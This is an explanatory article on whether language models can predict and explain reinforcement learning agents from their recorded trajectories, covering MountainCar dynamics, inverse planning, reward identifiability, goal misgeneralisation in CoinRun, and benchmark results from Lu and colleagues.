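# Can language models form useful mental models of reinforcement learning agents from their interaction histories?

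## Trajectories, policies and mental models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Training often produces a neural network whose rule for choosing actions is encoded in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. However, people can record what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it got. They can then give that record as text to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask what the agent will do next, what its goal is, or why it acted as it did. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named this task "agent mental modelling" in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, and hoped that language models might one day act as intermediaries between opaque agents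 and the people who deal with them. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what people ask the language model and what they compare its answers with.

### A car that drives the wrong way

MountainCar, which Andrew Moore introduced in his 1990 doctoral thesis, is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill to the flag at the top. The table shows three consecutive moments from one agent's run in Lu and colleagues' collection. Lu and colleagues report the positions and velocities, and the actions and rewards follow from the rules of the task.

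| Step | Position | Velocity | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.40838 | +0.00174 | push left | −1 |
| 26 | −0.40849 | −0.00010 | push left | −1 |
| 27 | −0.4104 | −0.0019 | ? | ? |

The flag is at position 0.5. At step 25 the car is drifting slowly towards it, but the agent pushes the car the other way, then does so again.

The rules explain why. According to Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the documentation of a widely used version of the task, the position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and the velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4. At each step the agent picks one of three actions, which the software numbers 0 (push left), 1 (no push) and 2 (push right). Every step costs a reward of −1, and the run ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. If x is the position, v the velocity and a the number of the action, the next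 velocity v′ and the next position x′ are

v′ = v + (a − 1)(0.001) − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

The middle term of the first line is the engine's effect, which adds or subtracts at most 0.001. The last term is the effect of gravity, which depends on the slope under the car.

When a car at rest at x = −0.5 pushes fully right, the engine adds 0.001 to its velocity. The cosine of −1.5 is about 0.07, so gravity subtracts a little under 0.0002, and v′ comes to about 0.0008. The car moves to about −0.4992, still about one unit from the goal. The slope then gets steeper, and from about −0.39 onwards gravity pulls back harder than the engine can push. If the car keeps pushing right at every step, it stalls at around −0.27 and rolls back.

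The agent in the table faced much the same problem, and it drove away from its goal because it needed a run-up. By the formula, if it had pushed right from step 25 onwards, the car would have stalled just short of −0.35. If it instead kept pushing left, as it had begun to do, the car would cross the valley and climb the opposite slope to about −0.95. That is far enough, because a steady push right carries the car to the flag from rest anywhere left of roughly −0.85.

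The formula also recovers the actions in the table. Between steps 25 and 26, the velocity decreased by about 0.00185. Gravity at that position accounts for 0.00085 of the decrease, and the remaining 0.001 can only come from a full push left.

### States, policies and dynamics

Researchers describe tasks like this one as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states (here, pairs of position and velocity), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the dynamics, which govern how a state and an action lead to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The dynamics of many such processes involve chance, but in MountainCar only the starting position is random.

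An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. According to OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, the agent aims to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards it collects. In MountainCar the return is minus the number of steps, so a policy that reaches the flag in 100 steps beats one that needs 150. *Part 1* also notes that an agent may see only part of the state. A MountainCar agent sees all of it, which leaves little room for a mistaken belief about where the car is. Questions about belief make most sense for agents that can't see the whole state, such as one that has to search behind closed doors.

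A trajectory, or interaction history, is the recorded sequence of states, actions and (sometimes) rewards from a run. Both the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics shape it, so anyone who wants to learn about the observed agent has to separate the two. If the policy depends only on the current state, earlier steps don't affect what the agent does at step 27, and they are useful to an observer only as evidence of the policy. That evidence is incomplete, because a good agent visits few of the states it could have reached. A record of a hundred efficient steps contains almost no information about how the agent would behave with the car pinned against the left-hand wall.

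An observed agent need not have learned anything. A hand-written script also has a policy, as does a planning program that computes a new route each time. Experimenters like such agents because they know for certain what goal they built in. With a trained agent, they know the reward but have to find out what the agent learned from it.

### Putting a trajectory to a language model

Researchers usually write the record of the agent's interactions as text in a prompt and leave the language model's weights unchanged. This is in-context learning, in which the model learns about the agent only from the prompt. The alternative is to train the model further on trajectories. This may well improve its predictions, but it tests something different because the results then depend partly on the new training.

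Lu and colleagues' prompts have a typical structure. The first part describes the task, covering what the numbers in a state stand for, which actions exist, how rewards work, where runs begin and end, and the dynamics formula. The second part gives a window of the most recent states, actions and rewards from one run. The prompt then asks a question, such as which action the agent will most likely take next. It includes the instruction "Think step by step" and asks for compact reasoning before the answer. Besides affecting accuracy, this chain-of-thought prompting leaves a written argument that people can inspect.

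A correct prediction may reflect knowledge of the task more than knowledge of this agent, for two reasons. First, the prompt includes the laws of motion and describes the agent as "optimally trained" for the task, so a capable reader could work out what a good agent would do at step 27 without looking at the history. Second, MountainCar has been around since 1990, so a language model may have seen its solution many times in training.

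Language models can also misread numbers presented as text. Given the three states in the table, Llama3-8b, a small open model from 2024, dropped the minus sign and replied that the car was moving right because its position was increasing. Lu and colleagues tested that model, its larger sibling and GPT-3.5, all far behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The journal version, *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), concludes that language models cannot yet fully model agents "through inference alone", but this may not hold for newer models.

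### What a mental model is

The term "mental model" comes from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to predict events and guide decisions. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, his example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts. Its output matches the tides, though nothing in it resembles the earth, the moon or the sea.

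Philip Johnson-Laird had a further requirement, that a mental model's structure correspond as far as possible to the structure of what it represents. In *Mental Models* (1983), he argued that people understand the world by building inner replicas of the relationships among objects and events. These replicas can be incomplete. *What are mental models?*, an overview from researchers who work on the theory, compares them to a stick figure, which omits the fingers but keeps the overall structure of a body.

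The difference between the tide machine and the replica matters for language models. A system that predicted the car's pushes by repeating the last push would often be right, since a swing from one slope to the other takes many steps. Yet nothing in that system would correspond to a hill, an engine or a flag. Tests that score answers can establish that the outputs match, but they give at best indirect evidence of structure, mainly by asking about cases in which a shortcut and a proper replica would give different answers. *What are mental models?* argues that network representations cannot be mental models at all, because networks cannot represent abstract concepts such as negation. That claim is hard to reconcile with how easily language models now handle negation in text. But the dispute is about the form of a representation, and one can measure how well a language model anticipates an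 agent without settling it.

A second definition, narrower and easier to test, comes from research on how people work with AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a person's mental model of an AI adviser as a function that maps each input to true or false, according to whether the person trusts the adviser to get that case right. The study tested this with a game in which players acted as assembly-line workers and judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a system called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and declining to rely on Marvin cost nothing. Accepting advice therefore made money on average only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, so players had to learn where it went wrong.

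On average, people learned over many rounds when Marvin, the system they observed, made errors. One worker learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. She learned those as a separate case, made another mistake on a red one, and only then concluded that small circles of any colour were the problem. Her model was partly right for most of the game, and she earned more as it improved. People also did better when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule rather than a compound one, which suggests that success depends on the observed system as well as on the observer.

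Lu and colleagues cite both works for the term. Their usage is closer to that of Bansal and colleagues, in that they judge the mental model by its answers, but it covers more than reliability. The language model has to predict what the agent does and what then happens to the car.

### Five separate abilities

"Understanding an agent" covers several tasks, and a language model's success at one is weak evidence that it can do the others.

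The most direct task is predicting the next action. At step 27 the likely answer is another push left. The next is predicting the effect of an action: if the agent pushes left, the velocity goes to about −0.0037 and the position to about −0.414. This requires knowledge of the environment, which is the same whichever agent is acting. *Zero-Shot Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Large Language Models* studies this ability on its own and identifies two difficulties for language models: a state consists of several numbers, and the calculation must include the action as well. Some test questions don't fit neatly into either category. Lu and colleagues also ask which action the agent took between two given states. As the arithmetic on step 25 showed, this can be worked out from the dynamics alone, so a language model could answer correctly every time without knowing anything about the policy.

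Naming the strategy means summarizing many actions as a rule that a person could follow. "Push whichever way the car is already moving" is a fair summary of how to solve MountainCar. It fits step 26 but not step 25, when the agent pushed left while the car was still moving slowly right. A good description of a strategy can get individual actions wrong, and a list of correctly predicted actions may not describe the strategy behind them.

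Attributing a goal or belief to an agent goes beyond describing its strategy to explaining what the strategy is for. Someone who saw only the three rows of the table, without a description of the task, might reasonably conclude that the agent wanted to go left. More rows would correct that mistake, but no amount of observed behaviour can settle every question about an agent's goals or beliefs.

The last ability is predicting what the agent will do in new situations, such as a start high on the left slope or a flag in a different place. Changing the start is easy because the MountainCar software lets an experimenter set the range of starting positions. Summaries that fit the old record equally well can lead to different predictions in these new situations. For example, an agent that has learned to seek the flag and one that has learned a fixed rhythm of pushes may produce identical trajectories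 while the flag stays in its original place, then behave differently once it is moved.

### What would make the model useful

A mental model is useful here if it brings a measurable gain over a simple baseline, meaning a predictor too crude to count as understanding. For MountainCar, Lu and colleagues compare against random guessing, which is right a third of the time because there are three actions. That baseline is easy to beat. Suppose an agent pushes left in 60 steps out of 100. A predictor that uses only the marginal distribution (how often each action occurs overall) can answer "left" every time and score 60 per cent. Repeating the agent's previous action may score higher still. A language model that scored 58 per cent would be well ahead of random guessing but worse than always answering "left".

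A mental model can improve the language model's own predictions, which most experiments measure. It can also improve the language model's play. In a repeated game of rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, so a language model that has noticed its opponent favors rock should do better than break even. Doing well on this measure requires the language model to use what it noticed to choose better moves.

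A language model's account of an agent can also be useful by helping a person predict what the agent will do. The fair comparison is with a similar person who saw the same trajectory without the account. This measure is the closest to what Lu and colleagues hoped for when they proposed language models as intermediaries. The result can also be worse than the other measures suggest, because a fluent explanation of the wrong strategy may leave a reader more confident and less accurate than the trajectory alone would have.

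## What behaviour can reveal about goals and beliefs

When a language model names the wrong goal for an observed agent, it may have reasoned badly, or the trajectory may have fitted several goals equally well. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know what an ideal reasoner could have concluded from the same evidence.

### From actions back to goals

A woman walking down a street pauses, turns and runs the other way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use her to show how much an onlooker has to supply. She may be taking an erratic route to the place she was always heading for, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand such as posting a letter. They propose that people handle such puzzles by inverse planning, which means asking which goal would have made the observed actions likely. In its simplest form,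 with one fixed goal, the calculation is

P(g | trajectory) ∝ P(g) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

π(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

The first line is Bayes' rule. g is a candidate goal, and P(g) is its prior, the probability the reader gave it before seeing the agent move. The state and action at step t are sₜ and aₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ, g) is the probability that an agent with goal g would take that action in that state. ∏ multiplies these probabilities over all the steps. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

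The second line is a rule called a softmax, which describes how an agent with a given goal behaves. Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing towards g. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, this is minus the expected cost of the journey, so shorter routes have higher values. β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and the larger β is, the more consistently it takes the best action.

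Suppose an agent in a corridor can only go left or right, and each step gives a reward of −1. A step away from the goal makes the journey two steps longer, because the agent has to come back, so the values of the two actions differ by 2. With β at about 1.1, the agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.9. If there is one possible goal at each end, a step right has probability 0.9 if the agent wants to reach the right-hand goal and 0.1 if it wants to reach the left-hand one. A reader who starts with even odds should therefore put the odds of the right-hand goal at 9 to 1 after one step right and 81 to 1 after two.

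If both possible goals lie to the right of the agent, the same two steps each have probability 0.9 under either goal. The odds stay even, however many steps the agent takes, until it reaches the nearer goal and either stops or walks on. A reader who confidently names one goal before then has made a mistake, even if the guess turns out to be right.

People seem to reason much like this. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 participants watched dots, introduced as intelligent aliens, move through mazes with three marked goals. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. While a dot was on the shortest route to both of two goals, they rated the two about equally. Once it had passed an obstacle and stepped towards one of them, they were no longer uncertain. The experimenters had scripted the paths, so the study is better evidence of how well the formula matches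 human judgement than of how well either would infer a trained agent's goals.

The answer also depends on the reader's prior beliefs. Someone who began by thinking the left-hand goal 100 times more likely would still lean slightly left after seeing two steps right, at odds of 100 to 81. It also depends on which goals the reader considers. In the third experiment, 23 people saw dots take routes that sometimes included an apparent detour, and then judged which route the same dot would take from a new starting point. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.96 with a version of the formula that allowed a stop on the way to the final goal, compared with −0.03 for a version that allowed only a single fixed destination. But a reader who allows enough intermediate stops can explain any path exactly, including a random one, so the formula has to give complicated goals a lower prior.

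### Many rewards for one policy

A reward function can express more than a goal location in the corridor, since it can assign a different number to every move. Recovering a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

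More than one reward function can always explain an agent's behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the one the reader observed. A less trivial example is MountainCar, where the agent loses 1 point per step. If it instead got 100 points for reaching the flag and nothing before then, and later rewards counted for less, the quickest route would still be best, so an optimal agent would behave identically under both schemes.

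Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a large and less obvious family of equivalent rewards. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* they showed that the best policies stay the same under what is now known as potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for taking action a in state s and landing in s′, and R′ is the new one. The discount factor γ reduces a reward for each step it is delayed. The potential Φ can assign any numbers to states, as long as it is zero where a run ends.

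For example, consider a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5, a goal at cell 5, a reward of −1 per step and no discounting (γ = 1). Let Φ be 15 in cell 0 and drop by 3 with each cell, reaching 0 at the goal. Under R′, a step right gives −4 and a step left gives +2. Walking straight to the goal is still best, even though R′ looks like the reward function of an agent that enjoys going left. The run ends only at the goal, so every step left requires an extra step right later, and the pair totals −2, as it did before shaping. Across a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on where the agent started, so shaping changes the total reward of every route from the same start by the same amount.

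Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may alter which policy is best.

How much remains ambiguous depends on what the reader sees. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works this out for many kinds of data. Its results assume unlimited data, a finite number of states, and a reader who knows the dynamics and has the right model of how the data arise. The table gives some of these results in plain terms.

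| What the reader sees | Which differences in reward remain invisible |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any that leave the same actions best |
| Trajectories of an agent that always acts optimally | The same, plus almost any in states the agent never visits |
| Trajectories of a softmax agent with known β | Potential shaping; moving reward among the possible results of an action while keeping its average; rewards for moves that can never occur |
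| The exact return of every possible run | Shaping with a potential of zero at the starting states; rewards for moves that can never occur |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of trajectory | Rewards for impossible moves only |

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. If the agent in the corridor never goes the wrong way, the reader learns that right is better than left but not by how much. If it goes the wrong way a tenth of the time, and the reader knows that β is 1.1, the reader can work out that right is better by 2.

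The last two rows need evidence beyond the agent's actions. Comparisons usually come from a person who watches two clips and picks the better one, while returns come from the task. Lu and colleagues' prompts listed the reward at every step, so their language models had little need to infer it. But the reward is part of the task, and an agent trained on it may have learned to pursue a different goal.

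### Rationality as a second unknown

So far the reader has known how good the agent is at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. But their reader already knows the agent's entire policy and the environment, so more observation couldn't help. They treat the agent as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The reader has to recover both parts from the policy.

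Without further assumptions, an agent's reward function cannot be inferred from its behaviour. For any proposed reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of the reward. The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward, a version of Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

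However, some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are about as simple as any pair that produces the policy can be. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a description of the pair must be at least about as long as the shortest description of the policy. A planner that ignores rewards, combined with a reward of zero, adds almost nothing to that minimum length. So does a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, combined with a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the policy does in each state.

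Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. In the softmax formula, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by Q, so flipping the sign of both leaves every probability the same. The agent walking right may want to reach the right-hand end and plan well, or want to avoid it and plan exactly backwards. For the same reason, doubling Q and halving β changes nothing, so an agent that cares a lot but is careless can behave exactly like one that cares less but is careful.

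Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account of a human's planner and reward is much more complex than the absurd pairs. Their evidence is informal, such as how much detail it would take to describe human biases. They also rely on a "reasonable" programming language, since any pair could have the shortest description in a contrived one. The sign problem doesn't depend on this conjecture. They conclude that a reader needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as sensible planning and which rewards are likely, and that these can't come from observation alone.

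### One path, two explanations

Beliefs add another unknown. Suppose a corridor has a closed door at each end, with coffee behind the left one and tea behind the right one, and an agent sets off to the right. It may want tea and know where the tea is, or it may want coffee and think the drinks are the other way round. In both cases it steps right with probability 0.9, so its path to the door looks the same.

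A reader can still use the formula by listing pairs of goals and beliefs instead of goals alone. Suppose the reader thinks tea and coffee are equally likely goals, and that there is a one in ten chance that the agent has the doors mixed up, whichever drink it wants. After two steps right, the odds in favour of tea are about 8 to 1, compared with 81 to 1 for an agent that can't be mistaken. More steps barely help, because the odds can never go above 9 to 1, the reader's prior odds that the agent has the doors the right way round.

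Other evidence would better distinguish the agent's goal from a mistaken belief. If the agent opens the right-hand door, sees tea and walks to the other end, it probably wanted coffee. If the reader knows that the agent looked behind both doors beforehand, a mix-up is much less likely. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller theory that includes what the agent can see, but their experiments assume that it sees everything, so its beliefs always match the maze. They left agents with incomplete information to later work, partly because exact planning for such agents takes too much computation.

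### A coin at the end of every level

These ambiguities matter in practice because an agent can have the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The levels varied a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

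When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not steer training towards one goal over the other, or help an observer of those levels tell which one the agent had learned.

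The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right, but further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". They also compared the agent with an imaginary one that couldn't see the coin but sometimes ran into it by accident. The real agent missed the coin less often, which may mean that it had some slight interest in coins. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that trained its standard agent on 100,000 generated levels, suggests that slightly better results than expected may just come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

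Agents made different mistakes in other games. One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the experimenters offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Another agent earned points for opening chests with keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

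CoinRun is also a hard case for a language model. Anyone who knows video games would expect the agent to pursue the coin, and a transcript of the training levels would fit that guess perfectly.

### What narrows the candidates

For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. On CoinRun's training levels, a reader who thinks the agent is trying to reach the coin and one who thinks it is trying to go right will correctly predict the same actions. More generally, Skalse and colleagues say ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Most of the data sources they study are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. So a high score for predicting actions in familiar situations is very weak evidence that a language model has identified the agent's goal.

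The protection disappears when the dynamics change. Suppose the corridor floor never slips, so that pressing right in cell 3 always leads to cell 4. No behaviour there can reveal how the agent would value pressing right and landing in cell 2. If the floor becomes slippery, that value can affect the agent's choices, and the reader may have inferred any number for it. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that can depend on where the agent lands. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar construction in a proof about causal models, which describe how actions bring about outcomes. The proof builds a model that matches the observed interactions exactly, then sets the outcome to 0 or 1 in cases the interactions do not determine.

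The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity from how one writes down a reward, such as its scale, from ambiguity due to running too few experiments. The first kind is unavoidable but fairly superficial. The paper shows that the right choice of environments removes the second kind, and that a small number of environments is enough in one of its two settings. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the use of multiple tasks, aiming to generalise to new ones.

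The corridor with two goals on the right shows why this works. If the agent starts between the goals, its first step multiplies the odds by 9, whereas twenty steps from the old starting point left them unchanged. In CoinRun, the equivalent experiment is to move the coin. But a language model given a fixed set of trajectories can't choose where the agent starts. It can at most point out that the trajectories don't settle the question, or suggest a test that would.

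Variety in training also helps, but by changing the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, and agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* reports a different fix: an agent learned to go for the coin after further training on the test levels, without any information about reward in those levels.

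An agent that wants the opposite and always chooses the worst actions for getting it behaves the same way in every environment, so observing more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that the agent acts optimally. This assumption is more reasonable for an agent whose training selected for high reward than for people, who have systematic biases. When Lu and colleagues told their language models that an agent was "optimally trained", they gave the models much of the information that the trajectory couldn't provide.

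People rely on assumptions like this all the time. Baker and colleagues' participants knew that the dots were heading for marked goals, and presumably assumed that a dot would prefer a short route. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, and infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A language model may have absorbed many of the same assumptions from human writing. These should help it interpret agents that behave roughly as people would expect, but mislead it about agents like the one in CoinRun.

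### Whether a policy has a goal

All this assumes that the agent has a goal. A trained network might just be a large collection of habits that happened to earn reward.

Langosco and colleagues offer a test for goal-directedness, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, that compares two explanations of a trajectory. The "agent" explanation is that the system is pursuing some reward, and the "device" explanation is that it follows a fixed policy with no goal behind it. The test calculates how probable the trajectory is under each explanation, averaging over many possible rewards for the first and many possible policies for the second. If the agent explanation makes the trajectory more probable, the system counts as goal-directed. The result depends on which rewards and policies the tester considers likely beforehand. One version of the test would require training an agent on every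 candidate reward, which is impractical, and Langosco and colleagues calculated the comparison explicitly only in a small grid world.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To adopt the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. He didn't think that everything had beliefs and desires, since saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what anyone could already predict about it. By contrast, saying that the CoinRun agent aims to go right lets us predict what it will do on thousands of levels that nobody has seen it play.

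Critics object that a system could behave as if it had goals and beliefs without having the internal structure they require. In a 1981 thought experiment aimed at behavioural tests of intelligence, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence because it only looks up replies. Similarly, a table that lists an action for every state could produce the same actions as a skilled planner without containing anything that corresponds to a coin or a destination.

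The two sides disagree about whether "goal" refers to a pattern in behaviour or to something in the mechanism that produces it. The difference can matter in practice. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and each had learned a different stand-in for the coin. On Dennett's view, the agent's goal is whatever best predicts its movements, so it depends mostly on the component that chooses actions. Someone who thinks goals are internal states has to say which component, if either, holds the goal, but a trajectory records only what the agent did.

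## Predicting an agent's actions and their effects

A trajectory records what the agent did at each step, even though it may fit several goals. An experimenter can therefore hide one action or state, ask a language model to fill it in, and check the answer against the record. Lu and colleagues built their study on such questions. The agents they studied had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning, whereas many other experiments use agents controlled by scripts or planning programs.

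### Four questions about each step

Lu and colleagues trained agents on a set of simulated control problems using standard algorithms, then recorded a few runs of each. MountainCar was the simplest. In Acrobot, two links hang in a chain, and the agent has to swing the free end above a given height using a motor at the joint between the links. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a rod upright. Other tasks involved landing a spacecraft and moving objects with a robot arm. The paper's text gives the number of tasks as seven, but its data table lists eight.

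The collection yielded about 2,000 questions, but some tasks contributed few. MountainCar had five runs of about 100 steps each, Acrobot three of about 100, and Pendulum three of about 50. Neighbouring steps in a run are also very similar, so 500 steps of MountainCar provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated situations would.

For each step, a program put the most recent states, actions and rewards in the prompt, along with one of four questions. It then extracted the answer from the model's reply and compared it with the record.

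| Question | What the model sees besides the recent history | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | The current state | The agent's policy |
| Last action | The states before and after the action | The dynamics |
| Next state | The current state and the action | The dynamics |
| Last state | The action and the state it led to | The dynamics, worked backwards |

Only the next-action question requires any knowledge of the agent's policy. The other three are about the environment, although knowing the agent's habits can help a model guess the last action. Lu and colleagues nonetheless group the two action questions as tests of whether a model understands the agent's behaviour.

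The scores below come from the 2024 preprint, which tested GPT-3.5, Llama3-8b and Llama3-70b. There appears to be no published rerun with models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores cover only these three older models. The publication list of Lu, the first author, includes papers up to May 2026 but no such follow-up.

### How often the models named the right action

The table shows average accuracy on the two action questions when the prompt numbered each step.

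| Task | Question | GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8b | Llama3-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (3 actions) | Next action | 81% | 69% | 87% |
| MountainCar (3 actions) | Last action | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Acrobot (3 actions) | Next action | 46% | 45% | 65% |
| Acrobot (3 actions) | Last action | 45% | 42% | 55% |
| Pendulum (10 bins) | Next action | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Pendulum (10 bins) | Last action | 21% | 2% | 14% |

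A random guess is right a third of the time in MountainCar and Acrobot, and all three models did better than that. In Pendulum, the action can be any number in a range, which Lu and colleagues divided into ten bins. A random guess there is right a tenth of the time, and Llama3-8b did much worse than that. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models did best in MountainCar because they already had common-sense knowledge about cars and hills, while harder tasks need more specialised knowledge.

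The last-action scores are more surprising. In MountainCar, the formula in the prompt determines the answer, as the calculation for step 25 showed. A model that did this calculation every time would score close to 100 per cent, but the best of the three models scored 80 per cent.

Llama3-70b was 10 percentage points less accurate at identifying the last action than at predicting the next one in both MountainCar and Acrobot, even though the last-action question contains everything in the next-action question plus the state that followed. Proper use of that extra state could only improve accuracy. Llama3-70b probably got most of its correct answers by estimating what an agent would do in that position, and the extra numbers may have interfered.

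### Two simple rules for the car

For MountainCar, Lu and colleagues report only a random-guessing baseline. Two slightly smarter rules, repeating the agent's last action and pushing whichever way the car is moving, would make a much harder test.

A rule that always predicts the agent's previous action is wrong only when the agent changes its action. In a run of 100 steps, the rule makes 99 predictions. It would match GPT-3.5's 81 per cent accuracy if the agent changed its action about 18 times, and Llama3-70b's 87 per cent if the agent did so about 13 times.

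An efficient driver changes direction far less often than that. Suppose a car starts at rest at −0.5 and pushes right until it stalls, at around −0.27. By the formula, a steady push left from there carries it past −1.1 on the opposite slope, and a steady push right then takes it to the flag. The driver changes action twice, so in a run of about 100 steps, predicting that the driver will repeat its last action would be right about 98 per cent of the time, well above the accuracy of all three language models.

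The recorded agent may have been less consistent. Lu and colleagues say that it occasionally acted illogically, and the rule makes two errors for every brief switch, one when the agent switches and one when it switches back. But an agent that often switched back and forth would struggle to finish in about 100 steps, so the rule would probably still have scored well.

The other rule, which predicts that the agent will push the way the car is moving, fails at step 25, where the recorded agent pushed left while the car was still drifting right. An observer who expected this agent to switch the direction of its push shortly before the car stopped would predict better than the rule, but only at a few steps in each run.

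The few steps around each reversal contain most of the evidence about whether a language model has learned anything about this particular agent, because both rules predict the other steps correctly. Llama3-70b's 87 per cent could mean that it predicted most of the reversals and made its mistakes elsewhere, or that it mostly continued the current push and missed them. An overall percentage cannot distinguish these possibilities without the two baselines. The scores show that the models beat random guessing, but do not show whether they beat a simple rule.

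The Acrobot scores need a similar check. If an agent uses only two of its three actions, it must use one of them at least half the time. Always predicting that action would be more accurate than GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8b, though not Llama3-70b. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the Acrobot agent chose each action, so it is unclear whether this applies to that agent.

### What the prompt contributes

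Lu and colleagues also varied the prompt, which gives some idea of where the models' correct answers came from.

Longer histories generally improved accuracy at first. The improvement then levelled off, and in some cases accuracy fell, as it did for Llama3-70b's action predictions. The fall was clearer when the models predicted states in MountainCar. This is odd, because a longer history includes all the evidence about the policy in a shorter one and adds more. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to handle so much data at once. They expect that thousands of trajectories might still help, but they did not test this. Runs in two of the three robot-arm tasks lasted only about ten steps, so the models had little history to use there.

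Numbering the steps had mixed effects. Lu and colleagues report that removing the numbers generally hurt performance in most tasks. Their averages allow 36 comparisons (three tasks, three models and four questions), and the numbered version scored higher in 21. It scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons for MountainCar, once by 12 percentage points, but in only 10 of the 24 for Acrobot and Pendulum. The benefit therefore seems largely confined to MountainCar, the easiest task.

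Removing the task description made most scores much worse in both MountainCar and Acrobot, even though the recorded numbers stayed the same. Including the dynamics equations improved predictions of both actions and states. Lu and colleagues see this as promising because a purely statistical method could not use a written description. It also means that some of the apparent insight into the agent came from reading about its task. Telling the models that the agent was "optimally trained" may have helped in the same way.

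The form of the answer mattered at least as much. In Pendulum, the models could either name the bin for the next action or give the action as a number. The scoring program converted numbers to bins, so the standard for a correct answer was the same. Llama3-8b's best accuracy was 11 per cent when it named the bin and 48 per cent when it gave a number. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 39 and 57 per cent. These are higher than the scores in the table because they are best results rather than averages.

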